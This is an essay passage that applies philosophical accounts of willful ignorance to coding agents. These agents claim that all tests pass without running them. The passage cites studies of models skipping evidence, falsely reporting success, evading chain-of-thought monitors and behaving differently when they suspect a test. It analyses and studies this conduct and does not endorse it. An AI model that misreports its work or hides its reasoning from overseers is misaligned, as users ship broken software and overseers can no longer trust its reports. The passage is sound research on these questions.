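### Giving a model the chance not to know

Tafveez's experiment resembles the dictator game with hidden payoffs because the model can decline morally relevant information. The model plays a professional about to launch a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. The model can inspect the safety evidence before launching. Tafveez varied the likelihood and seriousness of a problem, the cost of inspection, and how the prompt presented the evidence. Four models went through 900 scenarios, five times each.

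This table gives the percentage of runs in which each model inspected the evidence. The last column comes from a separate experiment with 50 selected scenarios.

| Model | Overall | Negligible → high severity | 10% → 70% chance of a problem | Free → 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48 | 15 → 89 | 40 → 53 | 100 → 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68 | 39 → nearly 100 | 60 → 74 | 100 → 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 51 → 98 | 60 → 81 | 100 → 32 |
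| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96 | 85 → nearly 100 | nearly 100 throughout | 100 → 72 |

The models looked at the evidence much more often when looking cost little or the stakes were high. The effect of the stakes is a little hard to interpret because the most serious problem, a bias against a protected group, also brought legal risks that the milder problems did not. The effect of cost is clearer. When Tafveez removed the cost from runs in which a model had skipped the evidence, the models changed their decision in at least 91 percent of those runs.

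If every problem would make the launch fail, looking at the evidence saves an average of 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10 percent and 105 points when it is 70 percent. A model trying to maximize its points should therefore refuse to spend 30 or 60 points on the evidence in the first situation and agree to in the second. The models described nearly all their decisions as this kind of calculation, but the chance of a problem affected those decisions surprisingly little.

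Tafveez also tested whether the models were staying ignorant to escape duties. In some versions, a model that inspected the evidence acquired a duty to fix any problem, which should reduce inspection if models have that motive. When inspecting deducted no points, the duty alone reduced inspection only to 86 percent for o3 and 96 percent for Sonnet. When inspecting deducted 60 points, the duty raised inspection from 33 to 47 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 72 to 92 percent for Opus. Tafveez suggests that mentioning a duty may make inspection seem like part of the procedure.

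The duty had a larger effect on o3 when it came with a possible delay or cancellation of the launch. In that case, o3 inspected free evidence only 40 percent of the time. Tafveez attributes this to the threat to the payoff and takes it as a reason to doubt that the model was being strategically ignorant. But Yaffe's courier also leaves the compartment shut because he might lose the job over what he finds, so protecting a payoff can be what makes ignorance willful. The parallel fails if asking can get the launch cancelled whatever the evidence contains, since the model would then be avoiding the cancellation rather than the information.

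None of the explanations for skipping the evidence counted as strategic ignorance under Tafveez's classification. This is weaker evidence against strategic ignorance than it seems, because the rules gave priority to expected-value reasoning whenever an explanation contained a comparison, and every prompt supplied numbers to compare.

The experiment also differs from our coding agent's situation. Each prompt told the model that it could look and what this would cost, whereas a coding agent has to think of running the tests itself. The system the model was about to launch was also not its own work. It is unclear how much instructions would help. In *Truthgate*, when the prompt forbade editing the tests and added "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it submitted the work as "done" in 4 of 12 runs, though it still disclosed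 the failing tests. The instruction therefore affected how the model described its work, but *Truthgate* did not test whether an instruction makes agents run more checks.

### What written reasoning reveals about motive

A command log can show that an agent ran no tests, and often that it had seen a warning. If the agent considered running the tests and decided not to, the only evidence may be in its chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works out what to do. An account based on motive depends even more on this evidence, because the log does not record the agent's reasons.

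Tafveez's results suggest that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to what affects its decisions. He changed one feature of a scenario at a time and checked whether the model's decision changed and whether its new explanation mentioned the feature. When he raised the chance of a problem, Sonnet mentioned this in at least 92 percent of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30 percent of cases. When he replaced scattered background records with the prospect of a named report, between 48 and 80 percent of decisions changed, depending on the model, but only 20 to 68 percent of explanations mentioned the difference. He chose cases likely to be sensitive to such changes, so the figures do not show how often this happens in general. The models also gave only short explanations with their decisions, and a longer chain of thought might reveal more.

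A model's chain of thought may reveal less than it used to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model's monitorability, roughly how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

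OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. Coding agents don't get that instruction in ordinary work, so Astra's reasoning may be more candid there. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation, and its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that this limits what its alignment results can show. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An agent that suspects a test might run checks that it would skip in ordinary use.

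If an agent writes that it will skip the tests because they would take too long, we have good evidence that it considered running them, but an agent's failure to mention the tests is only weak evidence that it never considered them. Likewise, if an agent's reasoning never mentions a wish for deniability, we cannot conclude that it had none.

Nobody appears to have measured how often coding agents consider a check and skip it, as opposed to never thinking of one. We also can't tell from the published rates of false reports how many true reports were made without a check.

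We also do not know what agents that skip their tests would have reported had they seen the results. This should be easier to find out for agents than for people, because a researcher could restart the agent from the point where it skipped the tests, give it the failing results and see whether it still reports success. Tafveez's experiment comes closest. When the evidence revealed a problem serious enough to require a halt, o3 halted in 88 percent of cases, GPT-5.5 in 94 percent, and the two Claude models every time. But these figures cover only runs in which the model had chosen to look. We cannot assume that the models would have halted as often in the other runs had they seen the evidence, just as we cannot assume that people who did not click the button in the dictator game would have acted like those who did.

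## Which account covers an agent that never checks

A coding agent changes a program, runs none of its tests and reports that all of them pass. Some would have failed, and the user releases a broken program because he believes the report. A second agent makes the same change, runs the tests, sees the failures and sends the same report. The unrestricted equal culpability thesis implies that the first agent, if it was willfully ignorant, is at least as blameworthy as the second.

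*AgentSWE* describes similar reports. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output in two trial cases, but it had never run that version. Qwen3.6 said that a web-research agent was complete and validated, with all its citations in order, one round after a judge had found no matching citations.

Unlike the courier, who says nothing about the compartment, the agent tells the user "All tests pass." This implies that somebody ran the tests, and the agent can see from its own log that it didn't. It therefore misleads the user about its evidence even if the code works. Since *Derry v Peek* (1889), English courts have treated a false statement as fraudulent if the speaker made it recklessly, not caring whether it was true. That leaves open whether the agent is as blameworthy for the broken program as it would be if it had seen the tests fail.

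### Whether it wants a defence

On Husak and Callender's account, the agent easily meets two of the four conditions for willful ignorance. Running the tests is a reliable, quick and ordinary way to find out whether the code works, and the agent doesn't do it. The agent must also suspect that the code fails. An agent that has rewritten part of a program and never run it has good reason to suspect this, but it may assume that the code works. In that case it is negligent at most.

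If an agent suspects a failure, its blameworthiness depends on whether it wants to be able to plead ignorance later. The blame it wants to avoid might be a low score from an evaluator or a complaint from the user. An agent that skips the tests because they are slow or its budget is running out is only reckless.

Husak and Callender also require that the desire be conscious, and some evidence suggests that models often mislead people without any such thought. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studied games in which models made public promises and then broke them. A language-model judge rated the reasoning behind 20,428 lies for awareness of deception, on a scale from 1 to 5. For most models, the majority of lies were rated low. The judge could rate only the awareness that models put into words, and an unchecked report differs from a broken promise. Still, if agents write unchecked reports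 in the same unreflective way, few of these reports meet the requirement of a conscious desire.

This account therefore doesn't cover an agent that skips the tests just to collect its reward sooner. That agent is like the tax adviser who didn't ask for receipts because he wanted his fee, and he seemed no better than his colleague who wanted deniability. But the condition does cover agents that would test even less if someone inspected their logs, and developers have special reason to worry about those.

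### Whether it would have lied or told the truth

Under Wieland's Ignorance Counterfactual, we ask whether the agent would still have reported success if it had seen the failures. *FeatureArc* (2026) provides some relevant evidence by testing coding agents on software whose features change in stages. After a stage failed, agents did not notice the error during the next stage in 94.9 percent of cases. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

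This suggests, but does not prove, that many agents would have done better had they known. The agents that noticed an error may have been more careful than the rest, and repairing an error is different from admitting one. But if our agent would have repaired the code or admitted the failure, its motive is not bad on this test, no matter how carelessly it wrote the report.

Wieland prefers the Difficulty Counterfactual, which asks whether the agent would still have done wrong if doing right had been easier. The agent could have done right either by running the tests or by writing "I have not run the tests." The admission takes almost no effort. If anything makes it difficult, it is the risk that an evaluator will give a less impressive report a lower score. So we should ask whether the agent would still claim success if the admission could not lower its score.

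Suppose the agent would still not check even if checking were easy, although it repairs every failure it sees. It then passes the Ignorance Counterfactual but fails the Difficulty Counterfactual. I find it hard to accept the second result without knowing more, because the agent may end every job with "all tests pass" only because it has seen thousands of reports that end that way. Such a habit would persist however easy we made it to do right, but it would show little about how the agent weighs the user's interests.

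### Whether skipping the tests was a choice

To apply Yaffe's model, suppose that the agent gains 10 units from reporting success and loses 2 by running the tests, and that a broken program does the user 200 units of harm. These numbers are invented, but a harm a hundred times the loss from checking is plausible. Yang and colleagues found that dealing with a false or unsupported claim, once a user had challenged it, took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. If that agent time were the only harm, a test run of just under eight seconds would give the same ratio.

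If an agent sees the failures and still reports success, the weight it gives to the user's interests, *s*, must be below 10/200, or 0.05. If it skips the tests while suspecting a failure with probability *p*, *s* must be below 0.05 + 2/(200*p*). This limit is 0.07 when *p* is 50 percent, close to the limit for the agent that knew, and 0.25 when *p* is 5 percent. Even 0.25 is far below Yaffe's illustrative minimum of 0.75, so the agent would still be culpable, but much less so than one that had seen the failures. The limit is higher at 5 percent because the agent would have to test twenty jobs, giving up 40 units in total, to catch one failure on average.

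So far we have assumed that the agent either runs the tests or claims success. Suppose it can also admit that it hasn't run them, which reduces its reward by 2 units and leads the user to run the tests himself. The agent then prefers to claim success only if 10 − 200*ps* is greater than 8. At a suspicion of 50 percent, its *s* must be below 0.02. This limit is lower than the one for the agent that saw the failures, because that agent would have lost all 10 units by being honest and this one would lose only 2. But if an evaluator gives no reward for untested work, the agent loses 10 units by admitting it, and the limit from this comparison rises to 0.10.

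The agent can also repair its code, while the courier can do nothing about the marijuana except turn down the job. If the agent could repair half of all failures without any burden to itself, both original limits at 50 percent would fall by 0.025, to 0.025 for the agent that knew and 0.045 for the one that skipped the tests, because each agent passed up a chance to earn its reward without harming anyone.

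Poor tests have the opposite effect. In *FeatureArc*, 73.8 percent of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing, but only 52.7 percent of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4 percent of all stages. So about 23 percent of the correct stages, and only 30 percent of the faulty ones, ended without the agent's own tests passing. Suppose the agent gives up its reward whenever a test of this quality does not pass. At a suspicion of 50 percent and a cost of 2 units, the agent's refusal to run the test shows only that *s* is below 0.10, the same as for an agent that cannot check at all. The agent has much less excuse for skipping good tests that the user has supplied.

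All the limits on *s* that are inferred from skipping the tests assume that the agent preferred skipping them to running them. If it never considered running them, it had no such preference. We know only that it preferred claiming success to giving up its reward, so its *s* is below 10/(200*p*), which is 0.10 if the agent thought failure 50 percent likely and 1.00 if 5 percent likely. If it did not suspect a failure at all, its report is compatible with any *s*. The comparison with a knowing agent then no longer holds, because Yaffe's argument relied on what the refusal to look revealed, and this agent never refused.

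An agent may also think of the tests but pay little attention to the user. If its attention, *a*, is 0.25, the limit at 50 percent rises from 0.07 to 0.28. Such low attention probably explains many false reports. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a user's request and the record of a tool that had failed, then had them write to the user. With ordinary instructions, 22.8 percent of the responses falsely claimed success. When the models had to fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, 0.8 percent did.

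The form is much more likely to have drawn the models' attention to what they had not established than to have made them care more about users. But it came with explicit rules about what to claim, and Zhu and colleagues did not test its parts separately, so the models may simply have been following instructions.

Coding agents usually think of testing. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that they ran some kind of test in 99.7 percent of cases. If a model almost always runs tests and omits them once, the omission needs explaining. The model may have decided against testing or lost track of it after a long series of edits, and the log looks the same in both cases.

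### Whether suspicion created a duty

On Sarch's account, the agent had a strong reason to run the tests as soon as it suspected that the code might fail. Running them would have taken little effort, so the agent had almost no excuse for not doing so. On his wider reading of "deliberately", the agent can be deliberately ignorant without wanting to remain ignorant, because an agent that decides to send its report without running anything can be certain that it will not find out whether the code fails.

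This table compares the limits from Yaffe's original comparison, without the options of admission or repair, with the simple sum we used for the courier. The check's burden of 2 units reduces the blame for skipping it.

| What the agent did | Yaffe: *s* is below | Sarch: units of disregard |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the failures and reported success | 0.05 | 200 |
| Suspected failure at 50 percent and skipped the tests | 0.07 | 198 |
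| Suspected failure at 50 percent and could not test | 0.10 | 100 |
| Suspected failure at 5 percent and skipped the tests | 0.25 | 18 |
| Suspected failure at 5 percent and could not test | 1.00 | 10 |

The two methods give more similar results for this agent than for the courier. Under both, when the agent's suspicion is 50 percent, skipping the tests is nearly as bad as knowing, and at 5 percent it is much less bad. If the tests are free, the results diverge again. At 5 percent, Yaffe's limit falls to 0.05, the same as for knowledge, while Sarch's sum rises only to 20.

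An agent that suspected a failure but never decided whether to test is not willfully ignorant. It might still fall under the rule Sarch proposes for iterated reckless ignorance.

Suppose an agent makes a series of edits, notes after each one that it should run the tests, and moves on even though it may run out of budget before it runs them. It resembles the accountant who kept putting aside her client's invoices. If we assume, as we did for her, that each postponement adds half the blame of a refusal, and we ignore the resources testing would use, the agent becomes as blameworthy as if it had known after two postponements at a suspicion of 50 percent, or after 38 at 5 percent.

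A standing habit across many jobs is different because it isn't a series of failures leading up to one report. Suppose a model skips the tests for a thousand users. Skipping them for one user doesn't keep the model ignorant about the next user's program, and without a shared memory it cannot know that it has skipped them before. The habit is evidence about each job, but it is ambiguous. It could mean that the model regularly decides against testing or that it never makes a decision at all.

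### Experiments that would tell the accounts apart

A court usually has to infer a person's reasons from a single episode, but a researcher can give the same agent the same job hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. The following table lists five such changes and what the results would show.

| Change | If the agent's conduct changes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Put the failing results in view before it reports | It admits the failure, so its ignorance made a difference. On the counterfactual approach it is less blameworthy than a knowing agent. | It still reports success. On the counterfactual approach it is as blameworthy as a knowing agent, if it is responsible for not having checked. |
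| Make the tests free | It runs them, so the cost explains why it skipped them, and Yaffe's limit for costly checks applies. | It never thought of them, saw no use for them or preferred not to know. |
| Penalise false reports only when the agent has seen a failure | It runs fewer tests. This is the best evidence of a deniability motive. | It probably has no such motive, or does not understand the penalty. |
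| Add warning signs, such as an error message | It runs more tests, so suspicion guides its conduct. If it skipped them despite some suspicion, it breached Sarch's duty. | It did not register the signs, or it suspected a failure and did nothing. |
| Raise the harm to the user, with the agent's reward fixed | It runs more tests, so it gives the user's interests some weight. | Its regard or its attention is low. A reminder about the user could help show which. |

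Zhu and colleagues came close to testing models that could see the failure. In the first three models they tested, false claims of success were near zero when the request was neutral, but reached 85 percent in tasks that forced a choice. The tasks also differed in content, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is a reason not to ask what "the agent" would have said had it known, since the answer may depend on how the user asks. Also, a model that claims success after the test runner crashes knows only that it has no result, so it is more like our agent than like one that saw the tests fail.

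When Tafveez made the check free and attached no duty to it, all four of his models checked every time. If coding agents behaved the same way, few would refuse a free check as the courier does in Yaffe's core case, though they would first have to think of checking.

Nobody appears to have penalised agents only for reports they knew were false. Suppose the tests are free, the agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a failure, and it loses 20 units for a false report only if its log contains a failing result. An agent that cares nothing for the user gets 10 units by skipping the tests. If it runs them, it gets 5 on average, because it has to admit failure half the time. If it loses 20 units for every false report, it gets 0 on average by skipping the tests, so it does better to run them. An agent with an *s* of 0.30 would run them under either rule. The most informative result would therefore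 be an agent that usually runs free tests when nobody penalises false reports, but stops when only reports it knows are false are penalised.

The closest Tafveez comes to testing for a deniability motive is an experiment that removed the duty to fix whatever the evidence revealed. Without that duty, o3 inspected the evidence in 64 percent of selected cases in which it had declined before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed only 8 percent of such decisions, and GPT-5.5 changed none of its 23. So o3 may sometimes avoid evidence because of what it would have to do about it. But a duty to make repairs is not a penalty for lying, so this result does not establish a deniability motive.

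Agents seem to respond better to blatant warning signs. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that agents treated an explicit error from a tool as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8 percent. A stated probability may have even less effect. When Tafveez raised the chance of a problem to 70 percent in cases where a model had declined to inspect, o3 changed its decision in 9 percent of cases, GPT-5.5 in 19 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 66 percent. An agent can therefore have excellent reason to suspect a failure without that suspicion much affecting what it does. For Yaffe, the probability that matters is the one that guides the agent's conduct.

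Making the possible problem more serious had a much larger effect, changing between 79 and 100 percent of selected decisions to skip the evidence, depending on the model. The points for a successful or failed launch stayed the same, so this looks like some regard for the people affected. The most serious problem also brought legal risks, but across the whole benchmark, most of the increase in inspection came between low and medium severity, before those risks appeared. Medium severity also added two to three weeks of engineering work, so concern for the launch could still explain part of the increase.

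Repeated trials could give an estimate of *s* instead of only an upper limit. With our figures and a suspicion of 50 percent, the agent should skip the tests as long as its *s* is below 14/*H*. If it starts running them when the harm *H* reaches 400 units, its *s* is about 0.035. We couldn't estimate Jewell's *s* this way because he drove a car across the border only once.

### Whether a model can have motives or deserve blame

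One could object that a language model wants nothing and cares about nobody, so it deserves no blame whether or not it ran the tests. The equal culpability thesis would then be true of the two agents only trivially, because neither is culpable.

Philosophers disagree about what moral agency requires. Kenneth Himma argues that it requires consciousness. Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not sentient and so lack moral understanding. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without mental states. But they separated moral agency from responsibility, so even on their view we could call the unchecked report bad without blaming the agent for it.

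A partial reply is to define motive and regard by what they do. An agent has a deniability motive if it avoids tests because a failing result would expose it to a penalty. It has regard for the user to the extent that possible harm to him changes its choices. These definitions suit Wieland, who uses "motives" to mean facts that explain a person's conduct, even if they are not obvious to that person, and Yaffe, who already infers *s* from choices. Husak and Callender's conscious desire is much harder to define this way, because an agent could respond to penalties in exactly the right way without being conscious of anything.

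On the functional reading, a chess program also gives weight to its queen, yet nobody blames it for a careless sacrifice. So experiments could show that two agents give a user's interests equally little weight without showing that either deserves blame. That result would still help a developer decide how heavily to penalise an unchecked report compared with a knowing lie when training agents, and he could use it without settling whether models are conscious. He also doesn't need Yaffe's principle of lenity. We owe our fellow citizens a charitable reading of their conduct, but it isn't clear that we owe one to software, and a developer who always assumed the best would miss problems he needed to fix.

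Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that an AI system could meet the criminal law's requirement of knowledge if it received factual data and understood it. Our agent never received the test results, so even on Hallevy's view, a court would need something like the willful ignorance doctrine to treat it as knowing that they were bad. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Ryan Abbott and Sarch, argues that there is a coherent case for punishing AI by analogy with corporations, which also have no minds of their own. But it concludes that punishing AI is not justified, because it would require radical legal changes and could have significant drawbacks. Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

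### Whose ignorance it is

Even if the agent has no motives, a person who uses it may have a motive for staying ignorant. Suppose a company uses a coding agent to build software for customers. The manager suspects that the agent often claims success without testing. He could have it run the tests, but he tells his staff to turn them off so that, if a customer complains, he can truthfully say that every report was clean. We can tell that he meets all four of Husak and Callender's conditions without asking what the agent wanted.

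The manager's position resembles Pentalpha's in *Global-Tech*. The attorney who searched for patents didn't know that the fryer was a copy, and his ignorance was useful to Pentalpha because it was innocent. An agent that cannot run the tests could serve the manager in the same way. Criminal law already has a doctrine for people who commit crimes through an innocent agent, and Hallevy applies it to programmers and users of AI systems.

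A different manager might turn off the tests only to save money. Husak and Callender would call him reckless at most. On Sarch's account, he could still be as culpable as if he had known, because he suspected a problem and passed up an easy way to investigate it. Wieland would ask whether he would still have shipped the program if he had known it was broken, or if testing had been cheaper. Philosophers designed their accounts to answer these questions, and the accounts are easier to apply to the manager than to the agent.

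It is often unclear how much of an agent's conduct to attribute to the people who deploy it. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* tested Gemini 3.5 Flash in two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. When asked to act on a false claim that the repository's documentation contradicted, the model complied without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in one harness and all six in the other. With so few replies, the difference could be chance, but whoever chooses the harness may be choosing part of the model's behaviour. The same is true of whoever writes the instructions. If a deployer knows that a short form can nearly eliminate false claims of success, and leaves it out because customers like confident reports, he deserves considerable blame.

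The developer may not want deniability. Training could produce an agent that avoids incriminating test results only because agents that avoided them scored higher. The agent's ignorance would then work like a prepared defence, although nobody had prepared it. A motive-based account has difficulty with such a case unless it accepts functional motives. On Sarch's account, we can ask whether the developer suspected that the scoring had this effect and how easily he could have found out.

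The developer might appeal to Kozinski's reply about FedEx and say that he is certain some of his agent's reports are false but has no reason to suspect this particular one. That is a fair answer to the charge that he knew one user's program was broken. It is a weaker answer to the charge that he ignored the agent's habit of not checking, because he trains the agent that writes the reports, whereas FedEx does not pack the parcels. He also has access to the whole series of jobs, which no single run of the model has. A developer who learns of unchecked reports before each release, and each time puts off measuring how common they are, resembles the accountant with her invoices much more than the agent does.
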